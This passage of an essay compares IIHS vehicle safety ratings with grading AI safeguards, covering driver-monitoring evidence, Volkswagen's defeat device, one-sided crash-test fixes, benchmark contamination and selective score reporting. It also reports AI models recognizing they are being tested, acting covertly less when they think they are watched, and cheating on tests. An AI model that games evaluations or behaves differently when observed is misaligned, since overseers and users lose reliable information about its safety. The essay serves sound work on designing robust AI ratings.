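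The result for emergency braking supports one part of the IIHS safeguard grade. IIHS penalizes cars heavily if the automation works with emergency braking switched off, and the braking clearly prevents crashes. But most drivers leave it on, so forcing the rest to do so would reduce crashes by far less than the 49%.

The best evidence on attention reminders is about driver behavior rather than crashes. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study of 14 people, all new to partial automation, who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by detecting whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel. The drivers covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings. They responded too slowly to only 72 of these, which then escalated.

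Between the first week and the fourth, escalated warnings per 1,000 miles fell by 64%, but the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%. Around the alerts, drivers also spent more time looking away, with their hands off the wheel, or doing something else. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings escalated. A rater who looked only at escalated warnings would wrongly conclude that the drivers had become more attentive. The study shows that reminders can change behavior quickly without making people watch the road. However, it is small, and cameras that track drivers' eyes may be harder to get around than a sensor in the wheel.

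A companion study followed 29 drivers who each had a Volvo for a month. Volvo updated the car's attention reminders partway through the study. Drivers who had the car before the update became more distracted in the second half of their month. Those who had it after the update did not, but they were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers had also changed how they recruited people, so they couldn't tell whether the update made a difference.

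Owners' opinions are more encouraging. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), 87% of nearly 3,500 owners said they kept a camera-based monitor on most or all of the time, and 64% of those who used it agreed that it made them safer. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, a survey of 1,260 owners, also gives some support for rewarding systems that stay on when the driver steers. Owners whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Both surveys rely on what people say about their own driving, and people who buy different brands may differ in other ways.

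Crash investigations can show how monitoring fails. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. In San Antonio, the car warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. In the last five seconds, the driver glanced at the road three times, for a total of one second, and each glance reset the timer for the next warning. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using a phone. When investigators reproduced the driver's position in a similar car, the monitoring system classified looking at a phone near the top of the steering wheel as looking at the road.

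BlueCruise tied for the best driver monitoring in the first IIHS ratings, but the crashes are good evidence that better monitoring could still help. They can't show how often it would help, especially since the Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol and driving about 27 mph over the limit. Investigators also never hear about drivers who looked up in time because of a warning.

### Why AI harms are harder to count

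Skeptics can argue AI raters will never have evidence as good as IIHS has for its crash tests. Crashes killed 40,901 people in the United States in 2023 and injured about 2.4 million. Police and federal databases record which vehicles were involved, and people mostly agree on what a crash is. Even Frazier, who wants an IIHS for AI, admits the worst AI risks are much less visible.

If nobody has died in a pandemic that someone created with AI's help, F in the lives-saved formula is zero, so the formula gives zero lives saved however good the safeguards are. An excellent safeguard would have the same record as a useless one that no capable attacker had tried to defeat. A few years without such a disaster also prove little, because even if one happened every five years on average, there would be about a 37% chance of getting through the first five years without one.

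When AI contributes to a harm, people may be unable to tell which system was responsible. A criminal who writes malware might use two chatbots, an open-weight model and a search engine, and the victim would probably never find out which tools were used. If a teenager comes to harm after months of confiding in a chatbot, the chatbot may be one cause among several. Some harms may also be so new that nobody has a category for them yet.

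Attackers can also move from one AI model to another. Suppose 100 criminals ask a well-protected model for help and it refuses them all, but 90 of them then get the same help from another model. A simple comparison would suggest that the first model prevented 100 crimes, when it prevented only ten.

These are strong arguments against expecting a lives-saved figure for catastrophic misuse of AI, but they are much weaker for everyday failures, such as an agent deleting files it shouldn't or a chatbot missing a clear statement that a teenager is in crisis. Companies handle so many tasks and conversations that even a low failure rate could produce enough cases to compare. Raters could then check whether their grades predict these failures, though that wouldn't prove that the grades also predict catastrophes.

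Raters could count warning signs of rarer harms, such as requests for help with a weapon that get past a filter, but a drop in that count may not mean fewer of the harms themselves. Cicchino describes a field study by LeBlanc and colleagues in which hard braking was less likely with General Motors' Super Cruise on than when people drove manually or used adaptive cruise control. But Leslie and colleagues reported no meaningful difference in crash risk between GM vehicles with and without Super Cruise.

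IIHS began publishing grades years before it had proof that better grades meant fewer deaths. It introduced the side test in 2003, and Teoh and Lund published their findings on driver deaths in 2011. The wait for such findings was ten years for the moderate overlap test and 11 for the driver-side small overlap test. AI raters can reasonably start now too, if they say that their grades are unproven and collect the data to check them later. Because companies replace AI models much faster than drivers replace cars, raters would probably have to combine evidence from many models.

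### The data that AI raters would need

The IIHS study of Waymo shows how much safety research on a new technology depends on good records. Teoh and colleagues calculated that Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded cases that happened off public roads, that occurred while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris, which left 736.

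Human drivers don't report every bump to the police, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They decided that 22% would or might have been reported. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo car operating without a driver. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

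The researchers could make this comparison only for Waymo, because no other company had published enough mileage data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and ten involving Zoox vehicles, but without the mileage, nobody can tell whether those numbers are high or low. Waymo's average also combines very different results across cities. Its crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco, and 4% above in Austin, where there were few crashes to compare.

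Even these data are weak evidence about deaths. The human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash for every 45 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had about one in Waymo's 50 million. Waymo had none, which could easily be luck. The skeptics are right on this point, because good records can't make up for a lack of cases when the harm is rare.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report their mileage by month, location and whether a person was supervising. They also want the agency to identify one main record for each crash, use the same injury scale as police databases, and stop companies from redacting entire descriptions. AI raters would need similar rules for incident reports. Each report should state the model version, which safeguards were on, how serious the harm was and how the company found out about it.

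Companies that are better at detecting crashes may report more of them. Tesla filed about 85% of the reports of crashes involving partial automation that NHTSA received from July 2021 to December 2025. Its cars may account for some of that, but NTSB thinks much of the difference comes from how companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars usually send the information automatically. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from an online forum. Similarly, an AI company with excellent monitoring could report more incidents than a careless competitor, and lowering its rating for that would discourage it from monitoring.

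Raters also need a measure of how much each AI is used, like mileage for cars. Suppose one company reports 40 serious incidents in 10 billion conversations and another reports 10 in 1 billion. The first has four times as many incidents but a lower rate, four per billion conversations rather than ten. Raters should calculate separate rates for different uses, since helping someone write code carries different risks from talking to a lonely teenager. They would also need a way to check the numbers, which would come from the companies, as Waymo's mileage did.

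Finally, raters must record their grades before the harm happens. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index lowers a company's grade for serious incidents, so the grade will match the incidents reviewers already know about. A grade that predicted the next year's incidents would be much more impressive. For that test to be fair, the rater would have to publish a dated grade for a particular product or company and leave it unchanged.

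Raters would then need enough incidents to rule out chance. If two equally popular models had ten and five incidents, a gap that large would arise about 30% of the time even if the models were equally safe. If they had 100 and 50, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But something other than the safeguards might still explain the difference. To test for that, raters should copy Cicchino's check of slow roads and look at harms that a safeguard can't affect. If a model with a better weapons filter also deletes fewer files by mistake, some of its good record probably comes from something other than the filter.

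## How companies design to the test, and how raters respond

Even if a rater shows that its grades predict harm, they can become less predictive as companies learn what earns a good score. Designing to the test means improving what a rating measures without equally improving what it is meant to represent.

Companies design to the test to different degrees. If a carmaker strengthens only the corner of the car that the rater crashes, that is a narrow but real improvement, because people who hit something with that corner are safer. Taping over the seams in the bodywork before a fuel-economy test improves nothing, because customers don't drive taped cars.

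Volkswagen went further and sold diesel cars that could detect an emissions test. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), software turned the full emissions controls on only during testing, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The software recognized a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

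If a company improves only what raters test, they can test more of the car. If it prepares a car specially for the test, they can test one from a dealer instead. Neither response helps much against a product that recognizes tests, because it will behave well in any test it recognizes.

### One side of the car

The best-documented case of a narrow improvement began in 2012, when IIHS introduced its driver-side small overlap test. In this test, 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, a car's main energy-absorbing structures are in the middle half of its front end. A small overlap crash mostly misses them, so the force goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the firewall, and often drives the wheel back into the footwell.

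Most models did badly at first. Carmakers then strengthened the cabin, extended some bumpers and lengthened the side curtain airbags. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had made structural changes to 97 vehicles by June 2016, and that nearly three-quarters of those vehicles earned a good rating afterwards.

IIHS engineers had noticed, however, that some cars had the new structures only on the driver's side. For the Cars.com article *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, Mays asked every major carmaker whether it had made one-sided fixes. Honda said it protected both sides equally. Fiat Chrysler said it designed for real-world safety, not for outside tests. Toyota called the information proprietary, and GM, Nissan and Ford didn't respond.

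IIHS then crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings, and only one did as well. In the table, intrusion is how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the cabin.

| SUV | Passenger-side result | Compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar structural performance |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical structural performance, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
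| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

Honda's answer still seems fairly credible, since IIHS thought the difference in the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. Toyota's refusal to answer looks worse in hindsight.

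The engineers could not have found all of these differences by looking. With the bumper covers off, only the RAV4 and the Rogue were visibly different on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used a different material or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side. Some differences also have nothing to do with the test. For example, the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals in place brace the driver's footwell, and the passenger side has no such parts.

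The best evidence that carmakers were responding to the test comes from a smaller experiment. IIHS also ran its older moderate overlap test on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well enough for a good rating. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, pointed out that carmakers sell many of these models in countries that drive on the left, where testers crash the other side of the car. The RAV4 therefore protected both people in front in the moderate overlap crash, which raters tested on both sides, but mainly the driver in the small overlap crash, which only IIHS tested, on one side. Two cars are a small sample, but the result suggests that several raters with different methods are harder to design for than one.

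### Whether the quick fixes were a mistake

David Zuby, the research chief at IIHS, said the institute had encouraged the carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, and IIHS did not accuse them of cheating. A full redesign can be years away, and IIHS spokesman Russ Rader told Mays that a "Band-Aid" on an existing model was worth having because every crash involves a driver, while the passenger seat is often empty.

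This is a good defense, and it fits Schumacher and colleagues' finding that the driver-side test saved far more lives than the passenger-side one, although the passenger-side test is five years newer. IIHS would have done harm if it had withheld credit until both sides of a car were strong and carmakers had therefore waited for the next redesign.

The defense weakens with time, though. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reports that Ford reinforced only the driver's side of the Escape for the 2017 model year, well after the test began. The Escape was then rated poor on the passenger side. Ford responded that the car had earned good ratings in all the other IIHS crash tests (CBS News, *Ford Escape safety rating "poor" for new crash tests*). That was a reasonable reply, but those ratings revealed little about a crash that nobody had been testing.

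IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017 and required at least an acceptable result for its top award the following year. In IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), no car had a poor or marginal structure, and the most common problem was inconsistent airbag protection. Mueller thought some manufacturers had paid attention when IIHS published its 2016 small SUV results and said it might start rating the passenger side. Midsize cars may differ from small SUVs in other ways, so the two groups aren't a clean before-and-after comparison. Still, IIHS seems to have influenced some designs just by announcing a possible rating.

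### Who loses when a company games a rating

Gaming a rating sounds like a simple fraud on customers, but Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, found that customers can gain from it. In their model, a rating reflects both the true quality of the product and the company's gaming. For fuel consumption, where a lower number is better, this means:

official rating = true consumption − gaming

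Suppose a car uses 6 liters of fuel per 100 kilometers, but its maker games the test and gets it rated at 5. A buyer who trusts the rating expects to use 5 liters, a buyer who knows about the gaming expects 6, and a partly informed buyer expects something in between. The company can lower the rated fuel use by building a more efficient car, which adds to the cost of every car it makes, or by preparing the test car more cleverly, which is mostly a one-time cost.

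In 2007 the European Union announced limits on carbon emissions from new cars, and several countries began to base car taxes on the same official emissions figures. The test rules did not expressly forbid modified cars, and carmakers funded the laboratories that ran the tests. Testers removed side mirrors, taped seams and overinflated tires.

Reynaert and Sallee compared official fuel consumption ratings with 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 Dutch drivers. Official consumption fell from 6.2 liters per 100 km for cars released in 2006 to less than 4 for those released in 2014. Consumption on the road fell much less, from 6.5 liters for 2008 cars to 5.9 for 2014 cars. The gap between official and on-road consumption grew from about 12% at the start of the data to almost 55%, and it grew for every major carmaker. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since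 the new policies was false.

Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less carefully than other drivers. That could explain a constant gap, but hardly one that widened so much. The gap still widened after the researchers accounted for the model of car, the season and the distance driven. They had no direct proof of what happened in the laboratories and call the evidence suggestive, but they could think of no other plausible explanation.

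They then simulated how gaming affects buyers. The table shows the result per household if carmakers understate fuel consumption by 5% and buyers believe them completely.

| | No regulation | Rule requiring 5% lower consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from choosing the wrong car | −€17 | −€17 |
| Effect of changed prices | −€7 | +€232 |
| **Total for buyers** | **−€24** | **+€215** |

Without a fuel-efficiency regulation, gaming the test makes a car look more efficient than it is, so its maker can charge more for it. If there is a regulation, a carmaker that doesn't game the test would have to raise the prices of its less efficient models to push customers towards efficient ones. A carmaker that games the test can avoid this, and buyers share the savings.

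Buyers gain from gaming only if honest compliance would have cost them more than it saved them. In a version of the simulation where fuel-saving technology was cheap, gaming cost each household €375. Society can lose even when buyers gain. In the main simulation, gaming raised average fuel consumption by 6.3% compared with honest compliance, and people also bought more cars.

The simulation also shows why honesty is hard to sustain. With the regulation in place, one company that gamed while the rest were honest raised its profits by 38%. If one company was honest while the rest gamed, its profits fell by 16%. Without the regulation, the gain was 20% and the loss was 10%.

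If an AI grade only informs customers, the case without regulation is the closer comparison, and people who trust a gamed grade are worse off. If a government required a minimum grade, gaming could make AI cheaper for customers while leaving everyone else exposed to the harm. That matters more for AI safeguards than for most products, because many of these safeguards protect people who never bought the system. Customer satisfaction would therefore be poor evidence that a company hadn't gamed its grade.

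### Leaked questions and selected versions

AI companies can make real but narrow improvements too, as SpaceXAI did when it strengthened Grok's safeguards in only one of the five areas that FAR.AI tested. They can also improve their scores in ways that have no close equivalent in cars.

One way to design to the test is to train a model on the test itself, which a company can do by accident. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, which includes published test questions and often the answers. A carmaker that strengthens a door pillar to do better in a test does so deliberately.

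Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for this problem in a popular coding benchmark. They gave models descriptions of software bugs and asked which file contained each bug, without showing them the code. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time on the benchmark, but only up to 53% for projects outside it. The difference suggests that the models had memorized some of the answers, though part of it may come from what they had learned elsewhere about the benchmark's well-known projects.

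That benchmark measures competence, but a safety test could have the same problem. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a published test but only 70% of new requests on the same subjects. The 25-point gap would roughly measure how much the company had designed to the test, like the gap between official and actual fuel consumption. Raters could publish the gap alongside the grade. If a company had trained on the published questions, a small gap would suggest that its model had learned to be careful about the whole subject.

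A company can also try many versions and publish the best score. Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by having people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Chatbot Arena let some companies test versions privately and choose which scores to reveal. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Luck alone would make the best of 27 versions look better than it is. If all the versions were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score would be about 20 points too high on average. IIHS does the opposite in its safeguard tests by grading a car on the worst of three runs.

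Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the public release. The tuned version reached second place in April 2025, while the public version later came 32nd. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, not how safe a model is, but a company could similarly send its most cautious version to a safety rater. The simplest defense is to grade only versions that customers can use and to publish every score, including those for versions the company later dropped.

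### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, is the closest counterpart to Volkswagen's software. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, so the threat of a fine for cheating would not necessarily prevent it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People would do so 92% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Newer models are probably better at this.

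Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) found that models behave differently when they recognize a test, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding important information from a user. Across 26 tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested, and the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognizing the tests.

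By February 2026, evaluation awareness was interfering with outside assessments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment. In early testing, the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Declining was honest and better than publishing a good grade that meant little.

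The problem is probably worse for tests of how an AI agent behaves on its own than for tests of misuse. A made-up office with a planted secret can look artificial, but a request for help with a nerve agent looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. A model that refuses the tester because the request looks suspicious will therefore often refuse the criminal too. Filters that run separately from the model also don't depend on whether the model detects a test.

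Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring what its cars emitted on ordinary roads. AI raters could compare test results with records of real use, or build tests from real tasks so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Developers can also look inside the model, as Anthropic's researchers did when they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test and found that it misbehaved more in some cases. An outside rater would need the company's cooperation to repeat this kind of check on a closed model. Reading records of real conversations would require strong protection for users' privacy.

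### Policies written for the scorecard

A company can design a document to a test even more easily than it can a product. For example, it can work out what to write in a safety framework from SaferAI's published criteria. SaferAI helped G42 with its framework, which may well have improved the company's plans, and raters should want companies to take good advice. But G42's high score can't show whether anyone there works differently as a result.

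Specific commitments can also be weak. xAI's August 2025 framework says that a model can be released only if it lies less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they don't believe. A rater who gives credit for any numerical limit would reward this one, even though a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The benchmark's questions are also public, so a company could train on them. This doesn't show that xAI chose the limit to please raters, but raters should judge how demanding a limit is as well as whether it exists.

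Raters could make written commitments harder to game by choosing a few at random and asking for records that show the company carried them out. If a company promises in its framework to hold a review before each release, the rater could ask when the last review took place, who took part and what changed because of it. The company would have a reason to keep all its promises because it wouldn't know which ones the rater would check.

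### Choosing the test at random

IIHS's roof strength test pressed a metal plate against one side of a car's roof. The *Crashworthiness Evaluation Roof Strength Test Protocol* (2022) required engineers to pick the side at random for most vehicles. If the roof looked asymmetrical, they picked the side they expected to be weaker. A carmaker that reinforced only one side would therefore have had at best an even chance of having that side tested.

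Rader told Mays that IIHS might do the same for the small overlap test. The institute decided to test both sides, which costs more but gives passengers more information. AI raters usually can't test everything, so randomly choosing what to test is more useful to them.

Suppose an AI system can fail in ten equally common and equally harmful ways, and a rater can test only three. If the rater always announces the same three, a company can fix those, score 100% and leave 70% of the harm in place. The rater could instead draw three at random and not announce them in advance. The next table compares the two methods for a company that fixes the announced failures first.

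| Failure types fixed | Harm prevented | Score on the fixed test | Average score on the random test | Chance of a perfect score on the random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 100% | 30% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 8% |
| 8 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 47% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

There are 120 ways to choose three failure types from ten, and only one matches the three that the first company fixed, so its chance of a perfect score on the random test is 1 in 120. The random test also gives companies more incentive to keep fixing failures, because each extra fix adds ten points on average, while a fourth fix adds nothing to the score on the fixed test.

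The random test is fair on average but not every time. A company that has fixed five types has an 8% chance of scoring 100% and the same chance of scoring zero. Drawing six types instead of three would cut the standard deviation of its score from about 25 points to about 14. Raters could also use the same draw for every company in a round, publish it afterwards and make a new draw for the next round. If one type of failure is much more dangerous than the others, raters should test it every time and draw only the rest at random.

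Changing the test makes results harder to repeat, and raters have good reasons to want repeatable results. Palao's *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* describes how Euro NCAP has tried to keep results repeatable while greatly expanding the range of crashes it tests. One compromise is to vary a standard test. Under Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), laboratories check a carmaker's claims about how its car performs under altered conditions, such as a pedestrian crossing at a different speed. A carmaker can prepare for published variations too, but a car that handles many of them is more likely to handle a real street.

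IIHS could make similar changes to its driver-monitoring test. Its protocol describes the foam block that the driver holds, so a company could in principle train its camera to recognize that block. There is no sign that any company has done so, but IIHS could rule it out by sometimes replacing the block with another object, such as a paperback or a sandwich. AI raters can vary their requests even more easily, because software can reword a question thousands of times.

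### Keeping questions secret and the rater anonymous

Choosing questions at random works poorly if a company can collect them. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason, but to test a closed model, a rater has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. A carmaker normally gets no such record when a rater tests its car.

A rater can ask the developer to delete the questions and not train on them, although it may be unable to check whether the developer has complied. It can also write new questions for each round and hold some back. The held-back questions also let the rater test an older and a newer model on the same unseen material to find out whether the safeguards have really improved.

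IIHS buys its crash-test cars from dealers, while the European fuel test accepted cars that their makers had prepared. AI raters should generally follow IIHS's example and use ordinary customer accounts, because a developer that recognizes a rater's account could give it stricter filters without altering the model itself. To check for this, the rater could send the same requests from its known account and from several anonymous ones. If the system refused 95% of them on the known account and 80% on the others, and the difference persisted across many requests, the company would need to explain it.

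The check can fail if the company suspends the anonymous accounts before the rater has finished, or if the questions look like a test, because the model may then recognize that it is being evaluated.

### Retiring old tests and finding new ones

A test becomes less useful when nearly every product passes. IIHS retired its roof strength test in 2022 because virtually all vehicles were earning good ratings and a federal standard, phased in between 2013 and 2017, had become similar to the requirements for a good rating (IIHS, *Roof strength*). It has retired or replaced several other tests, including its booster seat rating, which it ended in 2024 because most boosters on the market had the top grade (IIHS, 2025).

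IIHS could retire the roof test safely because the law required strong roofs and carmakers were unlikely to weaken them. AI raters have less reason to expect safeguards to stay strong, because a developer can change them in days and a new model may fail a test that the old one passed. Raters should therefore drop an easy test from the ranking but keep running it, and publish the result if a model fails it.

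A test that everyone passes can also hide real differences. IIHS retired its head restraint test in 2022 because everyone was passing, but insurance claims showed that some good-rated cars protected people from whiplash better than others. To build a replacement, IIHS (2026) tested the seats from 36 vehicles at three speeds and looked for measurements that correlated with higher rates of injury claims. Results at 20 and 30 mph were useful, so the new test uses both speeds. Only four of the first 18 small SUVs tested earned a good rating.

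This method is promising for AI raters, who could likewise keep the test questions that best predict real incidents. But Marcy Edwards, who developed the whiplash test, said that researchers don't yet fully understand what causes these injuries. If what a test measures is correlated with an injury but doesn't help cause it, a carmaker could improve the measurement without protecting anyone. Raters who choose tests this way need to keep checking them against new claims or incidents.

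Field data can also reveal dangers that no one is grading, as it did for rear-seat passengers. In vehicles from the 2007 model year onward, belted people in the back had a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those in the front. Carmakers had made the front much safer with stronger cabins, airbags and better seat belts, but often hadn't added those airbags and belts to the back. After studying real crashes, IIHS added a rear-seat dummy the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old to its moderate overlap test and measured the injuries that rear passengers most often suffer. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) reports that all 15 small SUVs tested had good ratings in the original test, but only two earned one in the new version.

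Some people suspect that testing organizations invent new tests to stay in business, so AI raters need a good reason to make a test harder. They have one if people are being hurt in the way the test measures, or could plausibly be hurt on a large scale, but not if they only want the leading models to fail again. The Autopian's *A New Crash-Test Is Kicking Automakers’ Butts* gives a similar reason for accepting new crash tests. Its writer used to worry that endless tests would turn every car into a bank vault on wheels, but changed his mind because many modern tests represent common crashes.

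IIHS ran the moderate overlap test for 27 years before it put a dummy in the back seat. AI raters can respond to an incident much faster, but so can developers, who may block only the exact request that caused it. When raters turn an incident into a test, they should write many versions that vary the details but keep the same danger, and hold some back to run after the developer announces a fix.

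## What one grade covers and how long it stays valid

Even an accurate grade can mislead people who apply it to a product the rater never tested. IIHS warns that its safeguard ratings apply only to the specific models it tested, although a manufacturer may use the same system name on several vehicles. For example, IIHS rated Super Cruise marginal in a GMC Sierra, so the rating doesn't cover other GM vehicles with Super Cruise.

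One car can also earn two grades, because under the IIHS protocol engineers rate each mode of its automation separately if the modes have different abilities or make different demands on the driver. The Lexus LS offers Teammate, the top-rated system in 2024, and another system that was rated poor, with 120 demerits. A buyer who heard only that "the Lexus" was top-rated could end up with automation that takes no emergency action when the driver stops responding.

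An AI grade may apply to a company, a model, an app or a developer interface, which lets programmers send requests from their own software. A grade for one of these can be wrong for the others.

The Future of Life Institute grades whole companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that these grades don't certify how safely individual models perform, and are more useful for comparing how suppliers govern themselves. But the institute also looks at how each company tested its current flagship models. Anthropic's C+ therefore reflects both its work on particular models and policies that cover everything it makes, so a parent choosing a chatbot for a child would learn little from it.

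### The chatbot voting test

A dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows why the choice of product matters. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions that voters commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by the nonprofit's founder, reports results from 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

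In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained a mistake that could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers did part of their work through its developer interface, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's story on the findings. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers from the developer interface with those on the web and found them similar.

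Anthropic's objection is reasonable, and the testers' comparison is the right way to answer it. That comparison is more convincing the more questions it includes. Suppose the testers had asked 100 questions each way, and Claude had made mistakes in 33% of answers through the developer interface and 23% on the web. The difference could be due to chance, so the testers might call the results comparable even if the web version really was better. With 500 questions each way, the same gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. The nonprofit did its comparison internally, so readers would need the numbers to judge it.

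Meta made a similar objection in 2024, when it dismissed a test run through developer interfaces as meaningless. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes the test, in which Meta's Llama 2 falsely said that Californians can vote by text message. Meta's objection was reasonable if the test was meant to show how well its own chatbot served voters. But other organizations can build products on a model like Llama 2, and they need to know what it does without Meta's additions.

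Raters should therefore decide who will rely on a grade before they choose what to test. A voter who uses Claude's app needs a grade for the app, while a county election office building a helpline needs one for the developer interface. If the results differ, the rater should publish both. The voting test included three Google products (Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode), and a single company grade would have hidden any differences between them.

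A grade for one app may not even apply to everyone who uses it. Gardner found that 32% of questions asked in Spanish about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The length of a conversation can matter too. When NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates, all of them refused at first, so a rater who asked each one only once would have given all five full marks. After two or three prompts, four of them provided lists, often because the user claimed to be in a hurry.

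### How updates make grades stale

IIHS engineers install the newest software available for a car before they test it, but the software can change again before the grade comes out. The two Tesla systems in the March 2024 ratings ran software from before a December 2023 recall. IIHS hadn't tested the newer software that some owners had installed. It said it might adjust its ratings after software updates.

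AI grades go out of date faster. Of the eight companies in both of the latest two editions of the AI Safety Index, five received a different overall letter grade in the newer one. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition to make comparisons easier, but it added two, on safety incidents and military use, which may explain some of the changes.

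Individual models can change even more. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5.

A developer can also change an app without changing the model behind it. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice. During the voting test, the seven products also changed which sources they cited. Over the whole study, they cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media.

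Events can make a grade out of date too. An answer about registering to vote may be correct in September and wrong in October because the deadline has passed. *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) describes a study that asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions and collected over 16 million responses. The answers changed noticeably as developers updated the models and the election unfolded.

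### Version labels, expiry dates and retesting

The easiest remedy is to label each grade with the version tested. IIHS lists the two Tesla systems as version 2023.7.10, so an owner can compare that number with the one in the car. A chatbot user usually can't find out which filters and default instructions are running. AI raters should therefore record the date, the product and the settings as well as the model's name. Developers could help by publishing a version number that changes whenever they alter a safeguard.

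An expiry date would remove an old grade from view, which would help even people who never read labels. But it is hard to choose how long a grade should last. Suppose important updates arrive at random, once every two months on average. After one month, there is a 61% chance that the product hasn't changed, but after six months, the chance is only 5%. Grades would be much more accurate with a one-month limit, but the rater would have to repeat the whole test 12 times a year.

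IIHS limits each grade to certain model years, which gives the grade a rough expiry date. Its grades for the Tesla Model 3 cover 2021–23 cars, not 2024 ones.

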